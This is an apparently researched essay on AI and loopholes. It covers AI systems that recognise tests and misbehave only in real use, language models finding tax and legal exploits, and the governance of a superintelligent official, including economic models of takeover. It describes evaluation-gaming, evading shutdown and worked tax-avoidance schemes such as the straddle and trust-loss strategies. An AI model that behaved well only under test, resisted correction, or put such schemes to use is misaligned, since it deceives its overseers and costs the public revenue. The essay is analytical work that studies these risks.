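| Plans ahead and always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The second assistant gains only from flaws it inserts in real use. It does best by misbehaving about once in every 1,001 tasks, because inserting flaws more often would make it too likely to fail the tests. Even when the tests don't catch it, they force it to behave well nearly all the time. The tests are worthless against the third assistant, leaving the company exactly as uncertain as before.

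These figures assume that the company notices every flaw. If the assistant can write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, or one that nobody spots, it can also do so during the tests.

Running more tests doesn't always help. Suppose the assistant can't recognise a test but will sometimes see something in real use that no test could contain, such as a live customer's bank account. If this is likely enough, its best plan is to behave perfectly until it sees such a sign, so it will pass however many tests it is given. Agents on trial under a new set of rules could do the same, following the rules until they see evidence that the trial is over.

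Designers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. More capable AI systems should help them do this, but should also be better at spotting the remaining differences. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which ability will improve faster.

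## Tax codes and statutes searched for loopholes by AI

The simulated taxpayers in the AI Economist avoided tax by responding to a table of rates. Real taxpayers can also exploit the wording of the law, and US tax law has about 1.7 million words of statute and 11.4 million words of regulations. In a 2021 essay and a 2022 book, *A Hacker's Mind*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called this hacking, by which he meant doing something that a system permits but its designers did not want. He expected AI systems to hack laws as well as software. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) judged that this was still at an early stage but definitely coming.

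### Two anti-abuse rules that cancelled out

In 2014 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) moved to close a loophole that came from two of its own rules against tax avoidance.

The Killer B rule was aimed at US companies that avoided tax when bringing home cash held abroad. At the time, a US company owed tax on a foreign subsidiary's profits if it brought them home as a dividend. In the deals described in The Tax Adviser's *“Killer B” Anti-Abuse Regulations Are on the Way* (2014), the subsidiary instead bought some of its parent's shares and used them to pay for another company. The parent received the cash as payment for its own shares, so it owed no tax on it. The nickname comes from the "triangular B reorganization", the form these deals usually took. Wood (2014), in *Killing Killer B's*, dates the first IRS notice against them to 2006. According to the computer scientist Justin Hsu, in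 *Death, Taxes, and Formal Verification*, IBM then had a subsidiary buy the shares on a stock exchange instead of from IBM, and the IRS closed that route two days later. Under the final rule, the IRS treated the payment as if the subsidiary had given the money directly to its parent.

The Helen of Troy rule applies to US companies that move abroad by merging with a foreign company. If the American shareholders swap their shares for a majority of the foreign company's shares, they immediately owe tax on the rise in value of their old shares.

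A single deal could fall under both rules, so the regulations applied only the one that produced more income. But they counted income on which nobody owed US tax. The IRS's *Treatment of Property Used To Acquire Parent Stock or Securities* (2014) describes how taxpayers used this. Suppose American shareholders paid 60 for a company that is now worth 100.

1. A foreign company sets up a new US subsidiary, which earns a small profit of 1.
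2. The subsidiary buys 100 worth of the foreign company's shares and pays with an IOU.
3. The subsidiary gives those shares to the Americans in exchange for their company.

The Killer B rule treats the IOU as a payout of 100 to the foreign parent. The subsidiary has earned only 1, so only 1 counts as a dividend. The parent has put almost nothing into the subsidiary, so nearly all the rest counts as a gain on the parent's shares in it.

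| Rule | Who has the income | Income counted | US tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen of Troy | American shareholders | 40 | 8, if the rate is 20% |
| Killer B | Foreign parent | About 100 | 0.3, if the rate on the dividend is 30% |

Since 100 is more than 40, the Killer B rule applied and the Helen of Troy rule did not. But the United States does not tax a foreign company's gain on shares like these, so the deal cost 0.3 in tax instead of 8. Taxpayers arranged to owe that small amount because another clause exempted a deal from the Killer B rule if the foreign parent would owe no US tax on a dividend. An exempt deal could not use the Killer B rule to avoid the Helen of Troy rule.

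Hsu names Liberty Global's merger with Virgin Media as a deal that used this loophole. In April 2014, the IRS announced that the comparison would count only income subject to US tax. In the example, this cuts the parent's figure from about 100 to 1, so the shareholders owe their 8. The change applied to most deals completed on or after the day of the announcement, but the IRS did not formally propose the regulations until October 2023, in *Guidance Under Section 367(b) Related to Certain Triangular Reorganizations*.

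The clause that determined which of the two rules applied looks sensible on its own. To find the flaw, its drafters would have had to imagine an adviser who knew all the surrounding rules and asked whether the larger income could be untaxed.

### Software that reads the law

One way to automate the search for loopholes is to translate the law into a program and simulate how taxpayers act under it. In 2015 and 2016, Erik Hemberg and colleagues simulated tax evaders and auditors who adapted to one another. More recently, Peter Fratrič and colleagues let virtual agents explore everything a coded version of the law allowed, and used the agents' profits to identify suspicious strategies. But translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes a lot of work, and the translation may leave out a clause that makes a loophole possible.

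*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would look for tax shelters directly from legal text. The paper begins with *Peracchi*, a 1998 court case in which the judges ended their opinion by checking that they had not approved "some sort of exotic tax shelter". Their check took two paragraphs and covered only a few possibilities. With Shelter Check, a judge's clerk could upload the draft opinion, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing law to avoid tax. Congress could do the same with a bill, and the IRS with a regulation.

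Checking a new law is much easier than searching all the old ones. Suppose there are 100,000 existing rules, rulings and decisions, and each strategy combines two of them. A new rule creates 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing law contains about 5 billion. Real strategies can combine more than two pieces. The Helen of Troy loophole needed at least five: the two anti-abuse rules, the clause that chose between them, the exemption, and the absence of US tax on the foreign parent's gain. There are about 8 × 10^22 ways to choose five items from 100,000, so no program could try them all, and it would have to guess which were promising.

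A strategy that the accounting firm PwC sold for bringing home cash from foreign subsidiaries shows why even rules that seem harsh on taxpayers need checking. If such a subsidiary bought US property, its parent owed tax on an amount set by the property's "basis", which is normally what the owner paid for it. In 1974 the IRS had ruled that a company that swaps its own new shares for another company's shares has a basis of zero in the shares it receives. This is usually bad for the taxpayer, because a low basis means a larger taxable gain when the company sells. PwC's clients had the foreign subsidiary give cash and some of its own new shares to a new US company in exchange for that company's shares. They then claimed that the subsidiary's basis in the US company's shares was zero, so the taxable amount was zero too. The IRS revoked its ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light. Blair-Stanek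 and colleagues argue that Shelter Check could have flagged the problem in 1974, when one extra sentence would have fixed it.

### A test on 36 known strategies

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how close language models were to finding loopholes in tax law. They collected 36 strategies that people had used or could have used to reduce US tax. Twenty-nine came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions, four from court cases, two from well-known mistakes in the 2017 tax law, and one from an IRS news release. The IRS leaves out details that would help other taxpayers copy a scheme, so a tax expert had to work out the missing steps, which took at least nine hours per strategy.

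Each strategy has its own file with the relevant law, the starting facts, the taxpayer's goals, the steps, and a legal analysis of why the steps arguably work. In one strategy, a foreigner who owes no US tax has an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts the asset in a trust, and an American pays $20 to become the trust's beneficiary. The asset then moves to a second trust, over which the American has a power that makes them its owner for tax purposes. When the second trust sells the asset for $20, the American gets the $20 back and claims the foreigner's $80 loss.

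For each strategy, the expert also wrote a replacement step that would make it fail. In this example, the foreigner gets the power over the second trust, so the American can't claim the loss.

The researchers tested three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and, for comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, an older kind of model. They asked whether each strategy was correct, and separately whether it was at least viable. A viable strategy has a legal basis reasonable enough that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid a penalty, even if the strategy would lose in court. The table shows how many of the 36 strategies each model judged viable without seeing the expert's analysis.

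| Model | Original strategies | Broken strategies |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

An expert would have judged none of the broken strategies viable. The three reasoning models didn't call any of them *correct*, but this is weak evidence of skill, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken versions until the models stopped calling them correct. In the early drafts, the models often invented facts to rescue a strategy.

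False positives like these would be a serious burden in a real search. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strategies and 100 of them are viable. At o3's rates, it would approve about 97 of those and 300 of the others, so three-quarters of the strategies it sent to a human expert would be useless. At Claude Sonnet 4's rates, five-sixths would be. The real proportion might be lower, since the broken strategies in the test differed from good ones by a single step and many bad ideas are easier to reject. Blair-Stanek and colleagues reasonably argued in 2022 that missing a real strategy is worse than flagging a false one, because lawyers are better at judging strategies than at thinking of them. But checking false positives is expensive, since many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

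The models were also mediocre at completing strategies. When a strategy was missing one step, the best model supplied an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. In an earlier round, two older models had to write a whole strategy from only the law, the facts and the goals. The expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers and 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

One of o1-preview's successful answers appears to be a new tax strategy. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several people's money and passes its gains and losses on to them for tax purposes. It also uses a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. For example, a taxpayer might own 90% of the fund when one bet is up $100 and the other is down $100.

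1. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports a loss of $90.
2. The other members put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. The fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, and the taxpayer reports a gain of $10.

The taxpayer has a net loss of $80 to set against other income, although the bets broke even overall. The other members have a matching gain, so the group saves tax only if those members pay a lower rate than the taxpayer. Congress had restricted straddles, but the strategy gets around the restriction by closing both bets in the same year. The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier suggestion of the strategy.

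The models graded complete strategies poorly. The correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini, and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, which graded half the strategies higher than the expert did. In 2025, AI could already come up with a new loophole, but a human expert still had to identify which of its ideas worked.

### Flaws that can disrupt a government

Some legal flaws cause worse damage than lost tax revenue. Section 44(i) of the Australian constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but other countries' laws can make people citizens without their knowledge. The rule had not changed, but in 2017 several members of parliament learned that they were dual citizens. The deputy prime minister lost office, the government's majority was at risk, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

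Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, borrow a term from computer security for such discoveries. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows about it. A legal zero-day must meet five criteria:

- It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
- It takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
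- It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
- It takes weeks or months to fix.

Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI system could collect such flaws and use them to paralyse regulators at a critical moment. They give the example of New Zealand, which discovered in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly. The Helen of Troy loophole would not serve this purpose, since it disrupted nothing.

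To test whether AI systems could find such flaws, volunteer lawyers wrote nine puzzles. They took real laws, on subjects such as food safety, copyright and telecommunications, and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. In one puzzle, new definitions of technical terms matched their everyday meanings but meant the law no longer prohibited a range of harmful conduct. The models were given both versions and had to explain what had gone wrong.

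The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 10% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. It made ten attempts at each of nine puzzles, so its nine successes could all have come from one or two puzzles. Nine puzzles are too few to rank the models or to estimate how often they would succeed on other laws. The lawyers had cut the laws down to the relevant parts, which made the puzzles easier than a real search, but accepting only one answer as correct made them harder.

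All six models date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers chose models without internet search so that the models could not look up the original laws. The models in the tax study are of similar age or older. Their scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can find at the end of 2026.

### Results from 2026

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked. They took 32 real sets of rules, including rules on international tax, insider trading and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose plans that scored well under the old rules. A second AI system simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch and training continued.

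The model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the real amendments. Under the airline's rules, which rewarded cheap travel, it suggested booking a flight that connected in the city the traveller wanted to visit and skipping the last leg. It also advised taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the final destination, and not linking a frequent-flyer account, which could reveal the pattern. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments that closed loopholes in those rules.

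Some of this may be memory, because the loopholes and amendments are public and the model had probably read about many of them. The researchers also planted loopholes in the invented rules of 20 fictional worlds, where memory would help less. The trained model found 52% of these loopholes. An untrained copy that made many attempts found 61%, compared with 54% under the real rules. So the training helped only with the real rules, and a small model that anyone can download already had much of the ability.

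The model often refused when the researchers asked it to find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high-scoring plan instead. When they asked it to check its own loopholes, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. Making penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes it found.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that patching did not end the search for loopholes. They ran five sets of rules for 100 rounds, and in one, on drug patents, the model found 64 loopholes despite 58 patches. Many patches banned the wording of a plan without removing what made it profitable. But the highest scores mostly came early, and in the last round no plans passed in four of the five cases. The patches may have worked better than Liu and colleagues suggest, or there may have been so many that hardly any plan could satisfy them all. The second outcome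 would be a poor one for a real law, which has to allow legitimate activity.

The other new evidence comes from laws in force. In October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts reported in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* that they had used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded flaws in German law. Their examples rely on a rule in the German constitution. A government regulation must cite the part of a statute that authorises it, and any part of the regulation that the cited text doesn't cover is void.

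In July 2026 the government amended a regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's working papers confidential. The government's authority to regulate the council is in subsection 1a of the relevant statute, but the amendment cites only subsection 1. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, which could help someone who wants to see the papers. A court would have to decide, and the government might argue that subsection 1a itself requires it to settle these details "in the regulation under subsection 1".

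This flaw is a clerical mistake, whereas the tax strategies require a clever series of transactions. A patient reader could find it by comparing every regulation with the statute it cites. Few people would do that for thousands of regulations, but a language model can do it for little money. Ringe and Folkerts published only flaws that they thought would not cause serious harm, so their examples probably understate what they found.

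### How far law resembles code

In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal scholar Shapiro (2026) recalls a Yale class on tools that check software for certain kinds of error before anyone uses it. Microsoft used one such tool to find faults in the software that connects Windows to printers and other devices. Shapiro thinks that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them can find loopholes before lawyers do.

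Searching for loopholes with AI works best where the law is a calculation. *Software Engineering Methods For AI-Driven Deductive Legal Reasoning* (Padhye, 2024) treats a statute as a program and a language model as the computer that runs it. Programmers often test a program by stating a property it should always have and searching for a counterexample. Padhye applies this method to the US standard deduction, an amount of income that most taxpayers can subtract before calculating their tax, to test whether it could ever fall from one year to the next. From 2018 to 2025, the deduction for a single person was $12,000, "increased" each year for inflation since 2017.

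When Padhye asked Claude 3 Opus directly whether the deduction could fall, it answered no, because the law only mentions increases. But the law compares each year's prices with those of 2017, not with the previous year's. If prices were 10% above their 2017 level one year and 8% above it the next, the deduction would fall from $13,200 to $12,950 after rounding. A program that tried different inflation figures would soon find such a case.

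Courts have to deal with unclear facts and ambiguous terms, which Padhye's method leaves out. A computer runs a program as written, even if the result is absurd, whereas a judge can consider a law's purpose. In the United States, judges can disregard the form of a transaction and tax its substance, and the IRS reserved the right to challenge earlier deals on this basis when it changed its rules in 2014. Many other countries have general rules that let courts cancel the benefit of an artificial scheme. Ringe and Folkerts agree that courts neutralize most legal exploits through interpretation.

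The defence has limits because courts sometimes decide that the wording should prevail. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), business owners combined two tax breaks, one for exporters and one for retirement savings, to move profits into accounts where they could grow tax-free. The IRS argued that the payments were really dividends, but the appeals court allowed the tax savings because Congress had expressly created both tax breaks. Australia's High Court also refused to make an exception for members of parliament who had not known about their second citizenship.

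Courts also interpret tax law late, and only in the cases that somebody brings. Suppose a strategy saves $1 million in tax, and the IRS has a one in ten chance of noticing it and winning in court. If a taxpayer who loses has to pay only the missing tax, the strategy is worth $900,000 on average, before interest and legal fees. AI could make this worse by producing plausible strategies faster than tax agencies and courts can examine them.

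A broad rule that lets judges cancel any arrangement that seems contrary to a law's purpose also leaves honest taxpayers unsure what they owe until a judge has ruled. An AI system with access to thousands of past decisions may predict the ruling better than they can, which would give its users an advantage that the rule was supposed to remove.

### Checking laws before and after they pass

Legislators have advantages over the people who will try to avoid their laws. They can search for flaws before anyone has a financial interest in them, and fix a flaw by changing a sentence. They also have much less to check if the existing law is sound. In 1997, when Congress was creating the retirement accounts used in *Summa Holdings*, it could have checked them against the export tax break, then more than 20 years old, and banned the combination.

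Software can find two tax breaks that combine to save money, but someone has to decide whether the combination is a loophole to close or a benefit that Congress intended. The court in *Summa Holdings* had to guess which it was. A legislature can make such disputes less likely by writing down the purpose of a provision.

Tax advisers need only one strategy that works, can keep it secret, and can search with models that did not exist when the law passed. To keep up, a legislature would have to search its whole body of law again whenever models improved, checking 5 billion pairs of provisions instead of 100,000. Advisers with wealthy clients may also find it easier to pay for such a search than the IRS or university researchers. Each correction can also create new loopholes, as the rules against Killer B deals did.

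A government can respond quickly once it knows about a loophole. The IRS acted against IBM's version of the Killer B in two days, and its 2014 notice took effect immediately even though the detailed regulations took nine more years. Learning that a strategy exists is harder. In 2022 Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggested requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the public. They exempted public tools so that ordinary legal research and spreadsheets would not trigger the duty. That exemption would now leave a large gap, because the public can use models far stronger than the one that found the straddle strategy. A duty based on the size of the saving, or on how unusual the transaction was, would not have this gap.

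Researchers who find a loophole must also decide whom to tell. Publishing it lets legislators fix it but lets taxpayers use it in the meantime. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers and published only five, although they published the new one from o1-preview. Software companies can often send out a fix within days of a private warning, but fixing a statute usually takes a public vote, so taxpayers may learn about the loophole before the fix takes effect.

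## Governing an agent whose reasoning people cannot follow

A legislator who learns of a tax loophole can follow the steps that make it work. People may not be able to do that with the decisions of a far more capable AI system, which would matter most if the system held public office. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines such an official and asks which of the usual safeguards would still work. Unlike Hume's knave, who had bad motives and ordinary abilities, this official has extraordinary abilities and at least tries to do its job.

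### A superintelligent official

The official is a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than any person or human institution at most of the work of government. A constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can overrule, suspend, replace or abolish the system, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals.

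Rost judges this arrangement on six conditions, treats each as necessary, and first applies each to an institution that people already run.

| Condition | What it requires | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People have good grounds to accept its right to decide | A secret risk score in criminal sentencing |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces consequences for bad ones | Central banks |
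| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | The European Commission |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws |
| Resilience | The rest of government survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 |

Central banks are the closest comparison, because nobody elects them and few voters could check their models. They publish minutes and testify to legislators, and their leaders can be replaced when their terms end. These controls work because legislators, helped by staff economists, can check whether inflation is near its target. Legislators overseeing a superintelligence might see a good result without being able to tell what caused it. They might not understand its testimony, and there is no exact equivalent of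 appointing a new governor.

Rome's Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and that they could punish him for staying on. A superintelligence able to evade shutdown would have to accept it willingly, or face a barrier that no amount of intelligence could defeat. Nobody knows how to guarantee either. Rost leaves open that the system might accept correction because it finds people's trust useful, but that reason would last only as long as the trust was useful.

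Rost thinks better technology might solve the problems of accountability and corrigibility. The other four failures come from the capability gap itself and would appear in any version of the arrangement.

The philosopher John Rawls held that governments must justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess. On this view, an agent's power over people would be illegitimate if they could not follow its reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the score's limits and did not let it determine a sentence. The maker could have ended the secrecy by disclosing the method, but people might be able to read every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not follow it.

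The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. The European Commission is unelected, but courts, member states and the European Parliament can all resist it. By assumption, people lack the abilities they would need to resist a superintelligence, so on Pettit's definition it dominates them however well it behaves.

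Subsidiarity fails because the system is good at its job. Legislatures that see it succeed may give it more work. In an emergency it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it helped. The boundaries between tasks are also vague. Limits of this kind are already weak. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a proposed EU law, the Commission has to review it but can still go ahead. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on workers' collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but gave lack of support among governments as the reason.

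Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. In the 2008 financial crisis, national supervision was weak, banks held little capital and no one was watching the whole system. Each of these problems made the others worse.

### Which failures design could repair

Rost thinks subsidiarity and resilience can be repaired. Independent reviewers could enforce precise limits on the mandate, and several superintelligences with different goals could check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest a decision by an agent that outperforms its critics at everything.

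The repair for subsidiarity looks harder than Rost suggests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete. A mandate would have gaps too, and the system would probably see how to use them before its reviewers did. Having several superintelligences would improve resilience only if they neither colluded nor made the same mistakes.

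Rost also admits that legitimacy might be a technical problem. If the system's reasoning is only hard to access, better tools could translate it. Legitimacy is a problem for political theory only if no translation would help. Even full access to the reasoning may not be enough, since debaters can already build arguments in which neither side can find the flaw.

Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because each depends on people's ability to evaluate the official for themselves. Madison's checks depend on it too, since a rival branch has to recognise an encroachment before it can resist. By contrast, a secretive central bank can still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so one weak check does not disable the others. Suppose that each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three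 miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on the same experts to understand the official's decisions, and fail exactly when those experts do, they all miss it one time in ten.

An obvious objection is that Rost's premises already contain the conclusion. The conditions require people to understand and contest their rulers, and the imagined ruler is by definition beyond them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same conditions, so the conditions do not rule out everything. That answers only part of the objection, because the verdict on legitimacy and non-domination does follow almost directly from the definitions. The exercise is still a useful test of the safeguards because it shows which of them share a hidden assumption.

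### What economists know about stronger agents

Rost's official is an agent and the public is its principal. Economists have studied such relationships for decades, and in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Robin Hanson objected that a scenario by Paul Christiano did not fit their large literature on agency failures. In that scenario, AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, some of them seek influence, and people eventually lose control.

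The usual measure of such failures is the agency rent, the amount an agent gets beyond the minimum it would accept to do the work. If a plumber would do a job for $100 but charges $130 because the customer cannot tell how long it takes, the rent is $30. The rents in economists' models are typically modest.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched this literature and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts, and the models' results can change completely with the details of the task.

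Above all, the models usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that anyone could write a model of a principal who pays for such a result without foreseeing the method. The conclusion would be so obvious that economists have had little reason to write one.

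In Christiano's scenario, AI systems could earn ordinary rents while making people richer, then use their accumulated wealth in a later conflict. The loss to people would not have to appear as a large rent, and a model of the original contract would not include the conflict.

Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that if models that ignore this had failed to explain real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to improve them. He thought that anyone who considers AI different should build a model that shows it, and that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson conceded that a break with past experience counts against the scenario, but argued that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would naturally cause such a break.

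Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent if agents compete for the work, and Carlier and Davidson changed their claim that agents "will" get rents to say that they could. Carlier and Davidson had also argued that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they could not enforce contracts with them. One reader answered that people might not notice in time, or might find that the benefits outweighed the losses they could see.

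Hanson's argument has some force for AI agents roughly as capable as their users, but it is weak for a superintelligence because economists' evidence comes from human agents, whose abilities vary within a narrow range. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that mechanism design already has concepts for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. Those concepts may apply, but the standard remedies are less likely to carry over. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) expects one of these remedies, monitoring, to be costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying military security instead, where guards have sometimes killed the rulers they protected.

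### Trading with people or taking from them

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) builds a model of the kind Hanson asked for. The superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it.

In the mildest version, people can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the system's electricity. They will do so only if punishing it harms them less than leaving it unpunished. If a theft does 50 units of harm, the superintelligence trades when punishment would do people 30 units of harm, because the threat is credible, but steals when it would do them 70. In the model, people always notice the theft.

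Next, Thompson makes the superintelligence too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby that people can flee to. It can now either steal everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Suppose stealing brings in 100 this year and 10 in every later year, because many people have left, while skimming brings in 40 every year. The choice depends on how much the superintelligence values future income.

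| Value of next year's income compared with this year's | Total value of stealing | Total value of skimming |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 80 |
| 90% | 190 | 400 |

If δ is the figure in the first column, the superintelligence in this example skims when δ × (100 − 10) is at least 100 − 40, which means δ is at least two-thirds.

The same calculation applies when one superintelligence controls everything and nobody can leave, because people who lose everything stop producing much. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an "encompassing interest". Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital system can restore itself from backups and has no natural lifespan.

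In the last version, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can threaten to produce only what they need themselves, and it may then pay in advance for more. If it values a purchase at 20 and whatever else it could do at 15, it pays as long as a delay reduces the purchase's value by no more than a quarter. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and it is impatient.

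The results depend heavily on which choices each version gives its actors. Thompson presents the last version as the bleakest, yet people in it can receive the full market price because they can refuse to produce. In the monopoly version, people have no choices, and they pay tax and get nothing back.

A more serious problem is that the argument works only if the superintelligence needs human workers. Suppose it can take everything and then use machines to earn 60 a year from the same land. Stealing now earns it 100 this year and 60 every year after, which is better than skimming 40 a year, however patient it is. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, the superintelligence may prefer to leave zinc production to people and spend its time on something more valuable, even if it can produce zinc better than they can. But that protects people only while their work is worth more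 to it than the land and energy they use.

Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they would pay with. Thompson also says the model covers slavery, an outcome many people would also call a catastrophe, and notes that a patient owner would keep people healthy enough to work.

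### Superintelligences that restrain one another

Gans bases his prediction that superintelligences would keep one another in check on general equilibrium theory, which studies how agents with different preferences trade. Under certain assumptions, they reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This is a weak guarantee, because an economy in which one agent owns everything can also meet it. Gans himself mentions horses, which could not own property, so the economy carried on without them when machines replaced them. He therefore wants rules that protect human property, stop AI systems from owning physical things or using violence, and have the systems enforce these limits on one another. His argument depends mostly on these rules, because the theory assumes that agents respect property and does not show that a much stronger one would.

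*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) drops that assumption. In its "jungle" economy, any agent can take everything from a weaker one, so an AI system that is stronger than everyone and always wants more paperclips takes everything. But Gans assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by building other systems with specialised goals. To become that strong, the paperclip maker would have to build a system whose goal is power, and that system would take the paperclip maker's resources too. The paperclip maker therefore faces the same control problem as its human makers did, and decides not to build the system.

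Gans states where this argument fails. A system would not face this problem if it could improve itself without changing its goals, or if it could give its offspring exactly the goals it chose, which people have not learned to do. Copying could also be enough, because a copy of the paperclip maker on a faster computer would still have the goal of making paperclips.

Rivals may intervene even if the paperclip maker does not restrain itself. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a market like the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which other agents would offer more to stop paperclip production as it began to threaten them. According to the paper, this requires a "more-or-less level playing field". As with Hume's House of Commons, the protection also disappears if the rivals combine. People benefit only if the rivals have some reason to include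 them.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

These arguments all predict a superintelligence's behaviour from its goals. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the difficulty with such predictions, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge proposed a story about a superhuman intelligence, an editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

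Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did. Its programmers could not do that, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates the probability of every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer makes the same predictions about each program's next move, yet should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but better than it looks if Deep Blue does.

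A tester can know something about an actor without being able to follow its reasoning. From the actor's goal, the tester can predict which results it will push towards. Impossibility proofs cover even moves that nobody has imagined. For example, no intelligence can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the ciphertext alone. But to find the actor's best strategy, the method needs a list of everything the actor might do, and the tester cannot provide one except in very simple, closed settings. Examples are noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, and a sealed auction, where the only move is to bid a number.

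The real setting may allow actions that the model leaves out. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it will not knock over the board. The novice is right because the program can only output chess moves. A superintelligence with an internet connection and money could do much more than its designers had in mind.

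Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that knowing an AI system's goals already requires predicting its behaviour. A robot that seems to have learned to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors instead, and may start painting the ground when somebody gives it red paint. The objection doesn't undermine tests with hypothetical actors, because the tester chooses the actor's goals, but it matters when someone applies the result to a real system. Thompson's model describes a superintelligence that wants zinc, and nobody yet knows how to check whether a real one would want anything similar.

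Impossibility results can seem to prove more than they do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can decide, for every AI system and every input, whether the system will harm people. The proof uses a hypothetical system that runs some other program and harms people if that program ever stops. Predicting the harm would require predicting whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. The same reasoning rules out a general test for calculators, yet engineers still build reliable calculators because they only have to check the one they are building.

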